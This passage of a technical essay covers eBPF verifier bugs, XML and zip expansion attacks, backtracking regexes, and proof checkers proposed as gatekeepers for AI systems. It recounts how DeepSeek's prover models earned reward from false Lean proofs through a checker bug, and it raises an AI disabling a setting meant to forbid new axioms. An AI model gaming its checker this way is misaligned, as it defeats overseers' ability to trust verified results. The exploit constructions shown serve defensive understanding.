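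Most ordinary users can no longer load eBPF programs. Linux let any user load them from version 4.4, but its default configuration has forbidden this since version 5.16, released in January 2022, though an administrator can still allow it. The ban leaves the verifier's mistakes in place but greatly reduces the number of people who can exploit them. Someone who already has full control of the system gains little from doing so. Red Hat says it rated a 2026 verifier flaw only moderate because its enterprise version of Linux reserves eBPF for administrators.

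### How one wrong bound lets an access through

CVE-2020-8835, a flaw from 2020, came from a small mistake in how the eBPF verifier calculated the range of values a register could hold. eBPF programs can compare just the lower 32 bits of a register, and the verifier used these comparisons to narrow the range. It took the lower 32 bits of the register's minimum and maximum and wrongly treated these as bounds on the register's lower half.

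*CVE-2020-8835* (Paul, 2020) gives an example where this goes wrong. Suppose a register's minimum is 1 and its maximum is 2<sup>32</sup> + 1. The lower 32 bits of both are 1, so the verifier concludes that the register's lower 32 bits must equal 1. But the register could hold 2. The same mistake in decimal would be to conclude that every number from 1 to 101 ends in 01 because 1 and 101 do.

Suppose the program then uses the lower half as a position in a table that has only positions 0 and 1. The verifier approves an access to position 1, but the processor reads position 2, outside the table. Further arithmetic can make the error much larger. Paul won $30,000 in the Pwn2Own hacking contest by using the flaw to gain full control of a computer from an ordinary account.

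As a second defence, the kernel checked numbers at run time before adding them to addresses. However, Paul explains that it calculated each limit from the verifier's estimate of where the address already pointed. If that estimate was wrong after one addition, the limit for the next was wrong too.

In *bpf*, the message accompanying the fix, Borkmann (2020) describes another way the error was found. Anatoly Trosinenko tested the verifier with randomly generated programs, and one of them made the kernel hang. The verifier had classified some instructions as unreachable and replaced them with jumps to themselves. The program reached one of these jumps and looped there forever.

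Daniel Borkmann, a kernel developer, first tried to correct the calculation, but the corrected version added no information. If the upper halves of the minimum and maximum match, an earlier step has already found everything the calculation could add, and if they differ, the calculation adds nothing. Borkmann therefore deleted it. The faulty code had apparently reached the stable 5.4 version of Linux because a machine-learning system that selects fixes had misclassified it as one. Beattie (2020), in *CVE-2020-8835*, traces the contest flaw to the same change.

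Linux 5.7 introduced separate ranges for the lower 32 bits of registers, and with them another flaw, CVE-2021-3490. *bpf* (Borkmann 2021) describes a program that applies AND to two registers whose lower halves are known to be 1 and 2. The result is 0, because 1 and 2 have no 1 bits in common. The 32-bit code left the range to the 64-bit code, which set it fully only if all 64 bits of both registers were known. The verifier ended up with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 0, which no number can satisfy, but went on calculating with this range. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-3490 Detail*, attackers could use the error to read and write outside the permitted memory and run their own code.

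### Proving and testing the eBPF verifier

A tool called Agni can rule out many such errors. It translates the kernel's C code for each calculation into logical formulas and checks that the result covers every possible value. For addition, if x fits the description of one register and y that of another, x + y must fit the description the verifier calculates for the result. In its first study, in 2023, Agni was applied to 16 kernel versions. It found errors in older ones and proved that the range calculations in the newest were sound. Vishwanathan and colleagues report that the proofs for arithmetic and jumps now extend to the first test release of Linux 7.1.

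Hao Sun and Zhendong Su (2024) used testing instead, in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*. Their method takes a value that a register actually holds at some point and adds a check for that value to the program. If the verifier rules the value out, its analysis must be wrong. They found 15 new errors within a month, two of which could give an ordinary user full control of the system.

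Agni's proofs did not cover branches that can never run. Suppose a register's known bits show that it holds exactly 15, but its recorded range is 0 to 15, and the program tests whether it is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it treated the test as one that could succeed and narrowed the range to 0 to 10. When it later applied the known bits, it got a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10, then reset the register to "any value" and continued.

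This impossible range was less dangerous than the one from 2021 because the program could never take the branch, but the verifier could still reject a safe program over code that never runs. In one incident, valid networking programs from the Cilium project failed to load after a restart, and a cluster of computers lost its connections. Vishwanathan and colleagues have developed a fast, exact test for whether the five descriptions share any value. If they don't, the verifier drops the branch. The test adds 1.48% to the verifier's running time on average, and its central calculation, which they proved correct in Lean, is now part of Linux.

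Several flaws from 2026 were outside the calculations that Agni checks. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026) describes how the verifier kept a register's old range when the program loaded a new value. If the register had held 5 and the new value could be anything from 0 to 10, the verifier kept only the overlap and treated the value as 5. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53081* and *CVE-2026-43009* and CIRCL's *CVE-2026-43030 (GCVE-0-2026-43030)* (2026) describe flaws that made the verifier skip paths that earlier states did not cover. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026) lists more repairs from early September, including one for comparisons that made the verifier stop treating an address as possibly null.

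Even when the verifier calculates a value's range correctly, the running program can produce a value outside it. Linux can run eBPF through an interpreter instead of compiling it, and the interpreter divided the smallest 32-bit integer incorrectly. Starovoitov's *Merge branch 'bpf-fix-abs-int_min-undefined-behavior-in-interpreter-sdiv-smod'* gives the example of −2,147,483,648 divided by 2, which came out as 1,073,741,824 instead of −1,073,741,824. The verifier calculated the correct result, so an attacker could exploit the difference to reach memory outside the permitted area, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-31525 Detail*.

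A new verifier can also have bugs. PREVAIL is a separate eBPF verifier that began as a research project. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-53670* (2026) describes how it sometimes failed to update its record of where an address pointed after an addition when a register could hold more than one type of address. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-53706* describes how PREVAIL accepted 32-bit arithmetic on 64-bit addresses, which destroys their upper half.

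Even a correct verifier checks only the properties it was built to check. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine kinds of error that the Linux verifier accepts. For example, a monitoring program may reserve space for text, fill only part of it and then send all of it to the user. The verifier checks that the program may access the space but, for some privileged programs, not that the program has filled it. In tests with short commands, the unfilled part always contained what looked like kernel addresses, which could help an attacker plan another attack. *Heimdall*'s system, using the language model Claude Opus 4.6, found and repaired nine errors in real eBPF programs, and the developers have acknowledged and fixed eight of them.

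### Where the errors lay

The table compares some of the main flaws by where the error was and how it came to light.

| Flaw | Place of the error | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Java: constructors that caught exceptions (1996) | Bytecode rules | Study of the language and browsers |
| Java: numbers in place of references (1997) | Verifier | Examination of Java's verifiers |
| Java: two objects with one label (1998) | Verifier | Writing formal rules |
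| WebAssembly: errors in the specification (2018) | Bytecode rules | A machine-checked proof |
| Wasmtime: two addresses for one access (2026) | Compiler | A search with language models |
| eBPF: lower half of a range (2020) | Verifier | A hacking contest and random tests |
| eBPF: division of the smallest integer (2026) | Interpreter | A contributor's repair |

These published examples suggest that errors tend to occur where the work is difficult, though they don't show how common each kind of error is. WebAssembly's checker can be simple because the running program checks memory bounds, and the worst recent flaws were in the compilers that have to generate those checks. eBPF programs avoid most of these checks and their overhead, but the verifier has to reason about value ranges, known bits and execution paths, and a mistake about any of them can expose the kernel.

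Formal proofs have helped in both systems, as long as they matched the current code. Agni generates its formulas from the kernel's source, so its developers can repeat the proof for each new kernel version. Cranelift's model was separate from the compiler and fell behind it. The Bytecode Alliance now plans to automatically verify every change to the instruction rules as part of Wasmtime's development.

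## Small files that exhaust memory or time

The eBPF verifier rejects any program it cannot follow to the end within a million instructions, but most data formats set no comparable limit on the work a file can cause. A parser can read a valid file correctly, without accessing memory outside its own, and still exhaust the computer's memory or occupy its processor for hours. Even formats that are far from Turing-complete allow this, which security researchers call denial of service because other users can no longer get a response.

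### A billion copies in XML

XML is a text format for structured data, such as invoices, settings and office documents. A document can begin by defining abbreviations, called entities:

```
<!ENTITY firm "Ada Ltd">
<!ENTITY office "&firm;, Dublin">
```

If an XML document defines the entity `office` as "Ada Ltd, Dublin", the parser replaces every `&office;` in the text with that string. An entity may refer to other entities, but the XML specification, as quoted in O'Reilly's *XML in a Nutshell*, forbids it from referring to itself, directly or indirectly, so the replacement always ends.

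The billion laughs attack uses only these features. The first entity is the string "lol", and each of the next nine consists of ten references to the one before:

| Entity | Definition | Copies of "lol" | Expanded size |
|---|---|---|---|
| lol | The string "lol" | 1 | 3 bytes |
| lol2 | Ten times lol | 10 | 30 bytes |
| lol3 | Ten times lol2 | 100 | 300 bytes |
| lol4 | Ten times lol3 | 1,000 | 3 kB |
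| lol5 to lol9 | Ten times the previous entity | 10,000 to 100 million | 30 kB to 300 MB |
| lol10 | Ten times lol9 | 1 billion | 3 GB |

Each definition takes fewer than 80 characters, so the whole file is about 800 bytes long. In *It's just XML, what could probably go wrong?*, Heimes dates the first report of the attack to 2003 and notes that the parser needs more memory for intermediate strings. The listing in Sullivan's *XML Denial of Service Attacks and Defenses* (2009) stops at lol9, which gives 100 million copies, although Sullivan gives the figure as a billion.

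A parser could calculate the final size in advance with nine multiplications because no entity can refer to itself, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. Vulnerable parsers start copying without doing this calculation.

Some parsers limit how deeply entities can nest, but Amit Klein discovered a variant that needs no nesting. In Sullivan's example, the file defines a single entity of 50,000 characters and refers to it 50,000 times. Each reference, `&a;`, takes three characters, so a file of about 200 kB expands to 2.5 GB.

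A file of n characters can produce at most about n²/12 characters in this way, when half of the file defines the entity and the other half refers to it. Doubling the file quadruples the output, whereas adding one line to the billion laughs file multiplies its output by ten. The quadratic variant is less efficient but harder to spot, according to *CAPEC-491*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns.

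### Compressed archives

Zip files usually use a compression method called DEFLATE, which replaces repeated data with instructions to copy earlier data. One instruction can copy at most 258 bytes. zlib's *Technical Details* explains that an instruction needs at least one bit for the length and one for the distance to look back. One compressed byte can therefore hold four such instructions and produce 1,032 bytes. Ordinary files typically shrink only to between a half and a fifth of their size.

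A single layer of DEFLATE therefore cannot turn 1 MB into much more than 1 GB. Attackers got around this limit by putting archives inside archives. Fifield writes in *A better zip bomb* that the best-known example, 42.zip, is 42 kB long and unpacks to about 0.6 MB of further archives. A program that unpacks all six layers gets 4.5 petabytes (4.5 million GB). Other zip files contain a copy of themselves, so a program that unpacks every archive it finds would loop forever, even though the zip format itself has no loops.

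Nested zip bombs are harmless to most programs, which unpack only one layer. In 2019 Fifield constructed an archive that expands fully in one layer. A zip file ends with a directory that gives the position of each file in the archive, and several entries can point to the same compressed data. If 1,000 bytes of data expand to 1 MB, each additional megabyte of output requires only another 47-byte directory entry.

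Each file's name also appears in a header just before its data, however, and some programs reject an archive if the two names differ. Every file therefore needs its own header, although all the files must share the same data. Fifield's solution uses a DEFLATE instruction to output the next bytes unchanged:

```
header A | output next 31 bytes | header B | output next 31 bytes | header C | data
```

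File A starts after header A. The program outputs headers B and C as file contents, then expands the data. File B starts after header B, so it contains header C and the same data. File C contains only the data. The program therefore expands the data three times, although the archive stores it once.

Apart from its name, each file costs 81 bytes: 46 for the directory entry, 30 for the header and 5 for the copying instruction. An archive of X bytes with N files therefore has about X − 81N bytes left for the data, which gives:

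output ≈ 1,032 × N × (X − 81N)

The output is largest when headers and data each take half the archive, and is then about 3.2X². Fifield's examples show the growth:

| Archive | Unpacked |
|---|---|
| 42 kB | 5.5 GB |
| 10 MB | 281 TB |
| 46 MB, with the format's 64-bit extension | 4.5 PB |

A program can easily detect overlapping files, and Mark Adler patched the standard Unix unzip program to do so. Fifield warns against leaving the check to a separate filter, because two parsers may find different directories in the same zip file. A filter also cannot rely on the sizes stated in the archive, which may be false. Parsing from a formal grammar did not help either, since the example zip parser included with Nail, a parser generator, unpacked the 42 kB and 10 MB archives.

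### Regular expressions that backtrack

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. Regular expressions in the strict sense describe only regular languages, which a finite automaton can recognize in one pass. Many programs nevertheless match them by backtracking, where the program tries one way of fitting the pattern to the text and, if it fails, returns to the last choice and tries another.

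*Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) counts the steps for the pattern `.*.*=.*`. Each `.*` matches any number of characters, so the pattern matches any line that contains an equals sign.

| Text | Steps |
|---|---|
| x=x | 23 |
| x=xx | 33 |
| x=xxx | 45 |
| x= followed by 20 x's | 555 |
| 20 x's without an equals sign | 4,067 |

With n x's after the equals sign, all four counts equal n² + 7n + 15. The n² term arises because the engine tries different lengths for the first `.*` and, for each one, different lengths for the second. If there is no equals sign, every attempt fails and the engine starts again from each later character, so the work grows roughly with the cube of the length.

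Other patterns take exponential time. In `a?a?a?aaa`, each `a?` matches either one "a" or nothing. The pattern matches the text "aaa" only if all three `a?` match nothing, but a backtracking engine tries the other combinations first. With n optional letters there are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations. Cox (2007) found in *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast* that Perl needed over sixty seconds to match a text of 29 letters.

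The outage that Graham-Cumming describes affected Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for many websites. An engineer added a rule to detect malicious scripts in web requests, and the rule's regular expression contained the equivalent of `.*.*=.*`. The company was only testing the rule, so it blocked nothing, but it still ran on every request. Within minutes, Cloudflare's processors for web traffic were nearly 100% busy worldwide. Cloudflare lost up to 80% of its traffic, and service recovered after 27 minutes, once engineers had switched off the whole filter.

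Cloudflare's own staff wrote the pattern, and ordinary requests triggered the backtracking without any attack. The company's tests checked which requests the rules matched but not how much processor time the rules used. Weeks earlier, engineers had accidentally removed a safeguard against slow regular expressions while trying to reduce processor use.

In 1968, Ken Thompson described a way to match patterns without backtracking. The engine reads the text once and keeps a list of all the places in the pattern that it could have reached. If two ways of fitting the text lead to the same place, the list contains that place only once. The total work is therefore at most proportional to the length of the text times the length of the pattern. *Regular Expression Matching* (Cox, 2009) lists awk and egrep among the tools that work this way, and Perl, PCRE and Python among those that backtrack. Cloudflare,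 which used PCRE, decided to switch to RE2 or the Rust language's engine, both of which have guaranteed limits on running time.

These engines lack some features, such as requiring a later part of the text to repeat an earlier one. They are also still sensitive to the size of the pattern, which matters if strangers can supply it. The pattern `a{1000}` is short but stands for a thousand a's. *Regex engine internals as a library* describes a Rust engine that does backtrack but uses extra memory to limit the work, which makes it suitable only for small patterns or texts.

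### Termination and cost

A guarantee that a computation will end does not limit how long it takes. A useful guarantee has to limit time and memory in terms of the input's length, and that limit has to be within the computer's capacity.

| Input | Growth of the output or work |
|---|---|
| One DEFLATE stream | Proportional to the input, up to 1,032 times |
| One XML entity with many references | Square of the input |
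| Zip archive with overlapping files | Square of the input, up to the format's limits |
| `.*.*=.*` on text without an equals sign | Roughly the cube of the text |
| `a?a?a?aaa` and longer versions, with backtracking | Exponential |
| Nested XML entities | Exponential |

Banning recursion rules out endless expansion but not exponential growth, because definitions can still reuse one another. If each of k definitions refers to the previous one b times, the file's length grows with k × b, while the expanded text contains b<sup>k</sup> copies of the original string. Limiting definitions to plain text would still allow quadratic growth. To prevent growth altogether, a format would also have to forbid using any definition more than once, which would defeat the purpose of abbreviations.

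A better algorithm matches the regular expressions using little time and memory, because the answer is only a yes or a no. The XML files and archives can't be fixed this way, because any algorithm needs a lot of time or space to write out 3 GB of text, so a parser has to refuse the input or leave the text unexpanded.

### What budgets and timeouts miss

An expansion budget caps a resource without trying to recognize particular attacks, as do the limits that vocabulary extensions must declare in O'Connor's agent language. Expat, a widely used XML parser that comes with Python, gained such a budget in 2021. Pipping (2021), in *CVE-2013-0340 "Billion Laughs" fixed in Expat 2.4.0*, credits fellow developer Nick Wellnhofer with the idea of comparing total output with total input. By default, Expat stops when the output exceeds both 8 MiB and 100 times the input. The budget covers both nested entities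 and the quadratic variant.

But an input can exhaust a resource that the budget does not count. In 2022 Jann Horn of Google Project Zero reported that a chain of thousands of entities could crash Expat. The first entity was empty and each of the others referred once to the one before, so the expanded text was empty too. Expat handled each level with a nested function call, and the unfinished calls filled the stack. In *Recursion kills*, Pipping (2025) reports that 23,000 levels were enough on one machine. Pipping, who maintains Expat without pay, asked about 40 companies for help, and a developer at Siemens wrote most of the fix, which was released in March 2025.

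That September, Expat fixed a flaw that let a file of about 250 KiB make the parser reserve about 800 MiB of memory, roughly 3,300 times the file's size. Pipping reports in *Expat 2.7.2 released, includes security fixes* that automated testing found the flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-59375* rates it as important but not critical, because it does not let an attacker run code or read data. Debian's *CVE-2025-59375* describes the change as hardening and "not a vulnerability per se". OSV's *CVE-2025-59375* (2025) shows that Linux distributors were still publishing related updates in 2026.

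A small output can also take a long time to produce. The vulnerability database GCVE describes a billion laughs flaw in version 1.8.0 of ultimate-sitemap-parser, a Python library that reads lists of a website's pages. The library took over 20 seconds to process a million expansions. A million copies of a three-letter string take up only 3 MB, which is below the threshold at which Expat's default budget takes effect.

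When programs process a file in sequence, their expansion limits multiply. If a server decompresses an XML file before parsing it, DEFLATE can expand the file to 1,032 times its compressed size, and the parser may then allow a further hundredfold expansion. The total can reach about 100,000 times the original size without either program exceeding its own limit.

A program can avoid this problem with a streaming limit, which means producing the output in pieces and stopping once the final output passes a fixed total size, whatever size the file states. The limit has to cover the whole archive rather than each file, because Fifield's 10 MB example contains 65,534 files of less than 4.3 GB each. A streaming limit doesn't help with a regular expression that runs for hours, because its output is only one bit.

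Removing the feature is simpler where users can do without it. Sullivan recommends switching off entity definitions in documents, which stops all the entity attacks, including the chain that crashed Expat. Programmers have to do this everywhere, though, and Sullivan warns that many of Microsoft's XML classes created their own parser with unsafe default settings if the programmer did not supply one.

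Timeouts and memory limits work without knowledge of the format. In *XML DTD entity blowup*, from a 2003 discussion of entity attacks, Seifried suggested stopping any parser that used more than 5 MB of memory or 10 seconds of processor time. Seifried conceded that an attacker could still cause denial of service by sending many files that each stay just below the limits.

The limit also has to stop the process that does the work. Böck (2019, *clamav*) reported that Fifield's archives kept the virus scanner ClamAV busy for a very long time. When ClamAV ran as a background service, the service kept working on the file even after the scan was interrupted. Fifield recommends running the parser in a sandbox that limits its time, memory and disk space. As with the pickle files that scanners could not read, the safe choice is to block any file that reaches the limit, although this also blocks some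 large but harmless files.

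## Proof checkers that receive proofs from AI systems

A parser or an eBPF verifier has to determine what an input will do without a proof from the input's generator. Requiring the generator to supply a proof with each input simplifies the task, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Some researchers propose to control powerful AI systems by requiring such proofs from them.

### Gatekeepers that demand proofs

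In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that an AI system's calculations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. They propose setting precise limits on actions and requiring the system to prove that each action it recommends stays within them. A gatekeeper would block any action without a valid proof. People would not have to understand the AI system or trust its motives, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

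David Dalrymple and colleagues divide such a design into three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes the effects of actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model can leave out irrelevant detail, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

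Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson argues that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

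In a comment on Dickson's post, Omohundro replied that the halting problem is no obstacle, because engineers can design systems to be provably safe instead of trying to verify arbitrary software. This reply answers the objection from Rice's theorem but not the one about the physical world. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models with a measurable error. But the error measured in familiar situations may not be the same for new kinds of action, where a gatekeeper would matter most.

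Dickson's objection is weakest in mathematics, where people make the rules. Mathematicians already use proof checkers on AI-written proofs, so their experience tests the gatekeeper idea under favourable conditions.

### Why checking is easier than finding

A formal proof is a series of steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule. With ten possible moves at each step, there are a billion possible nine-step attempts, but checking one takes only nine comparisons with the rules. In logics strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof, but a simple program can check any proof it receives.

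Lean, a widely used proof assistant, treats each statement as a type and each proof as a value of that type:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Here h is a proof of "A and B". Its second part, h.2, proves B and its first part, h.1, proves A, so the pair on the right has the type "B and A". Java's verifier checks types in a similar way, but Lean's types can express whole theorems.

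The kernel, a comparatively small part of Lean, makes this check. People usually write proofs with commands called tactics, which search for a suitable value and pass it to the kernel. A faulty tactic may produce nonsense, but a correct kernel rejects it, so in principle only the kernel has to be correct.

Checking can still take a lot of time and memory if the proof consists of a long calculation. *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a discussion on the Lean community's Zulip forum, mentions an AI-written proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors. Checking it took several minutes and about 17.8 GB of memory.

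### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s, George Necula applied this division of labour to programs from strangers. The host computer publishes a safety policy, and its software turns the policy and the program into a logical formula. The formula might state that the program reads only addresses within an allowed area. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula explains that the sender must supply a proof of the formula, which the host can check quickly without knowing who the sender is.

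The host still has to trust the software that produces the formula. In early systems, it also had to trust the typing rules of the programming language. Appel and Felty (1999), in *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, showed how the sender could prove these rules too, so the host doesn't have to trust them.

In the 2014 paper that gave Dullien the idea of duelling machines, Vanegue argues that proof-carrying code has weird machines wherever the checked conditions leave out part of the real machine. The policy requires certain facts to hold at certain points in the program, so one proof can fit many programs, including some that do extra work between those points. An exception can also interrupt a block of instructions partway, so that the processor runs a sequence the proof doesn't cover. Vanegue describes an ideal system in which each proof fits only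 one program, but such a system would rule out even harmless optimisations.

A proof of memory safety is supposed to fit many programs, so extra work is a flaw only when it has an effect that the policy should have forbidden. Omitted parts of the machine are more dangerous, because they can make the proved property false. *Who Watches the Watchers* (2026) describes an example in lean-zip, a compression program. Its developers proved it correct in Lean, but they assumed that Lean's runtime, the C code that supports compiled Lean programs, was also correct. A crafted zip file of 156 bytes could make lean-zip request 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes of memory. The runtime then miscalculated the space it needed and reserved only 23 bytes, so the data could overflow.

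### Proofs that the kernel never accepted

A false result can appear to pass a proof assistant in four ways. The kernel can contain an error, the software around it (the front end) can misreport the outcome, the author can add assumptions or change settings, or the statement can mean something other than what readers think. The front end misled the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025.

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained two language models to write Lean proofs. In the last stage of training, a proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. The larger model reportedly solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a North American university competition. The smaller model solved 13 that the larger one had not, and Ren and colleagues credited it with discovering a technique that used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function for the sizes of sets.

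On 1 May 2025, forum member Wang Jingting pointed out that both examples of this technique in the paper relied on the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing substantial. `apply?` searches Lean's library for a theorem that would finish the proof, and is meant for use while writing a proof. If it finds nothing, it fills the gap with a placeholder called `sorry`, and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete.

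DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, in which `apply?` inserted a placeholder meant for gaps that Lean had already reported as errors, so Lean suppressed further messages about the proof. `Cardinal.toNat` caused another error by leaving a technical parameter undetermined. Because of this error, Lean never added the theorem to its list of proved results, but it suppressed the error message too. DeepSeek's checker apparently treated the lack of error messages as a successful proof.

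Forum members found three false proofs, two for PutnamBench problems and one among 439 published solutions to another collection, miniF2F. The other 438 solutions passed a recheck. According to Lean Zulip, DeepSeek revised its paper in July 2025 to acknowledge that the smaller model had used the bug on several PutnamBench problems, and removed the false miniF2F proof. The revised paper reports no such behaviour in the larger model, but it lowers that model's miniF2F score by one problem, which suggests that the larger model wrote the removed proof.

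The total number of false proofs is unclear, because forum users never saw most of the smaller model's 13 extra solutions. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) later found the same trick in another PutnamBench proof that the smaller model generated.

The larger model's PutnamBench score also fell, from 49 to 47, but for a different reason. All 49 proofs passed when the benchmark's maintainer, George Tsoukalas, rechecked them, but he found that two of the formal statements had mistakes that made them much easier than the original problems.

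*LeanTree* (2025), a tool for automated proof search, now bans `apply?` by default. This blocks one known trick, but other bugs may allow false proofs that don't use `apply?`. Forum members soon found another bug in Lean 4.19, where the command that lists a theorem's assumptions could report none for a false theorem. Lean still printed an error, so a checker that read both outputs would have detected the problem.

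### Added assumptions and changed settings

Every formal proof rests on axioms, which are statements the system accepts without proof. Most Lean proofs need at most three standard ones. An author can add more, and can "prove" any theorem in a single line by adding it as an axiom. A checker therefore has to list the axioms behind each result. This list exposed the false proof in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* because it included the axiom for Lean's placeholder `sorry`, although that word did not appear in the proof's text.

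The tactic `native_decide` adds an axiom less obviously. It compiles a calculation, runs it and accepts the answer, so the proof depends on Lean's entire compiler as well as on the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that compiler bugs have led to proofs of False, Lean's name for a contradiction. A generator that can prove False can prove any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

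A flaw outside the kernel also allowed the tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026). The flaw, in a function that extracts part of a text, affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The company found it while testing a code-review method with the language model GPT-5.6.

One forum member suggested a Lean setting that would forbid new axioms. Mario Carneiro, another member, replied that this would work until the AI system learned to switch the setting off. Anyone who checks proofs from an AI system has to keep such settings outside the file that the system writes.

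### Errors in the kernel

Researchers found two serious errors in Lean's kernel in July 2026, both with help from AI. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of them, which let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already fake results in simpler ways.

The other error was worse, because it also affected proofs that a separate process rechecked. Lean lets users define new types of data, and the kernel did not fully check some definitions in which one type contains another. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited this gap. Under the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof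 to a short proof of False. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found such errors in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. These errors are rarely a disaster for mathematicians, because a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts scrutiny. But if a proof checker approved thousands of routine actions, there would be no guarantee that anyone would check them again.

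### Statements that mislead their readers

In the 1990s the computer scientist Robert Pollack pointed out that readers of a machine-checked proof also need to know which statement the machine has checked. Freek Wiedijk later turned this into a test of whether a proof assistant correctly reads back the formulas it prints, and showed that many systems failed. The fault resembles a parser differential in which one of the two readers is a person.

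A deliberate example in the Lean forum discussion redefines the square root notation to return the number unchanged, and then proves that 2 equals the square root of 2. The kernel correctly accepted the proof because the statement it received was only that 2 equals 2.

Honest mistakes are more common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined about 10,000 formal problems, including versions of the same problem, and their automatic tools flagged 4,833 possible faults. For 398 of these, the tools produced evidence that Lean could check, such as a counterexample. Many of the faults come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives 0.

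Other statements are true only because their conditions contradict each other. Such conditions can never all hold, so any conclusion follows from them. DeepSeek's revised paper describes how its model used such a contradiction to "solve" a competition problem. In a safety specification, the same mistake would let a generator prove that any plan is safe.

### Rechecking and its limits

Rechecking tools deal with most of these faults by comparing two files. A person writes a trusted file that contains only the statement, with a placeholder for the proof, and the generator submits a file with the complete proof. SafeVerify checks that the submission contains the same theorem, in the form the kernel uses, and that it relies only on the standard axioms. It then runs the proof through the kernel again. SafeVerify rejected DeepSeek's miniF2F proof because the theorem was missing from the compiled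 file, and the redefined square root because the statements differed.

Rechecking tools can have bugs too. In January 2026, members of Lean Zulip (2026) discussed a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had passed SafeVerify. Some considered a newer tool, comparator, safer. Lean's developers recommend comparator for proofs that may be dishonest. Hulin's error did not affect it, but Kumar's did.

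A second kernel written by different people can add protection. The independent checker nanoda did not have the error that Kumar exploited in Lean. However, according to Lean, a single proof could exploit both that error and an unrelated one that nanoda's developers had only just fixed, and Kumar demonstrated this. If both kernels must agree, the generator needs one file that fools both, which makes an attack harder but not impossible.

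Neither a second kernel nor a comparison with a trusted file can detect a mistake in the trusted statement. *ProofGate* therefore adds tests for statements that contradict themselves or do not match the original problem. It scores this match automatically, so the score is an estimate, not a proof. A gatekeeper's trusted statement would have to include the world model and the safety specification, and no kernel would detect a harmful effect that both omit.

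## Whether optimizing systems find and use interpreter quirks

A gap in a gatekeeper's checker or specification does harm only if the generator finds and uses it. Specialists who went looking for unintended computers built most of the machines described so far. An AI system might exploit an interpreter's quirks (behaviour its designers did not expect) in three ways. It might stumble on a quirk by trying many variations and keeping whatever scores best. It might use a quirk it already knows about because doing so improves its results. Or it might deliberately combine quirks into a machine and then program it, as the makers of FORCEDENTRY did with the operations of an image format. A system that can stumble on a quirk may be unable to build such a machine, because building one takes a lot of understanding and stumbling takes none.

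### Search without understanding

Evolutionary algorithms show how far trial and error can go. They score a set of random candidates, then make the next generation from altered and recombined copies of the best. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used one to design a circuit on a chip whose wiring the user can change. The algorithm scored each candidate on the real chip rather than in a simulation. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) recounts that the circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without a clock or external components. Candidates scored higher when their outputs for the two signals differed more.

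After thousands of generations, the algorithm produced a circuit that could do this within a block of 10 by 10 cells. Some of the cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse if Thompson fixed them at a constant value. They apparently influenced their neighbours through physical effects that a wiring diagram leaves out. The circuit also worked less well in a different part of the same chip. Like the cache machines, it computed with hardware properties that programmers normally ignore. The algorithm had no model of physics, but its scores came from a real chip, so any physical effect that raised the score could survive. A simulation of the chip's digital logic would not have included these effects.

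Simulations have their own quirks, however. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one story, an algorithm designing a braking system for landing aircraft earned a better score for putting less force on the plane. It found that an enormous force overflowed the simulator's calculation and counted as zero. In another, a tool that repairs programs by evolution scored each candidate by comparing its output with a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file and output nothing, so the comparison found no difference.

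A third story is closer to a restricted format. In a 1997 student competition, programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, and one student evolved a neural network that was scored on winning. The network began to place pieces extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copies of the board to include the distant piece, ran out of memory and forfeited the game. Each move was only a pair of coordinates, and the distant moves were valid, so a recognizer would have accepted them unless it also limited the size of the coordinates.

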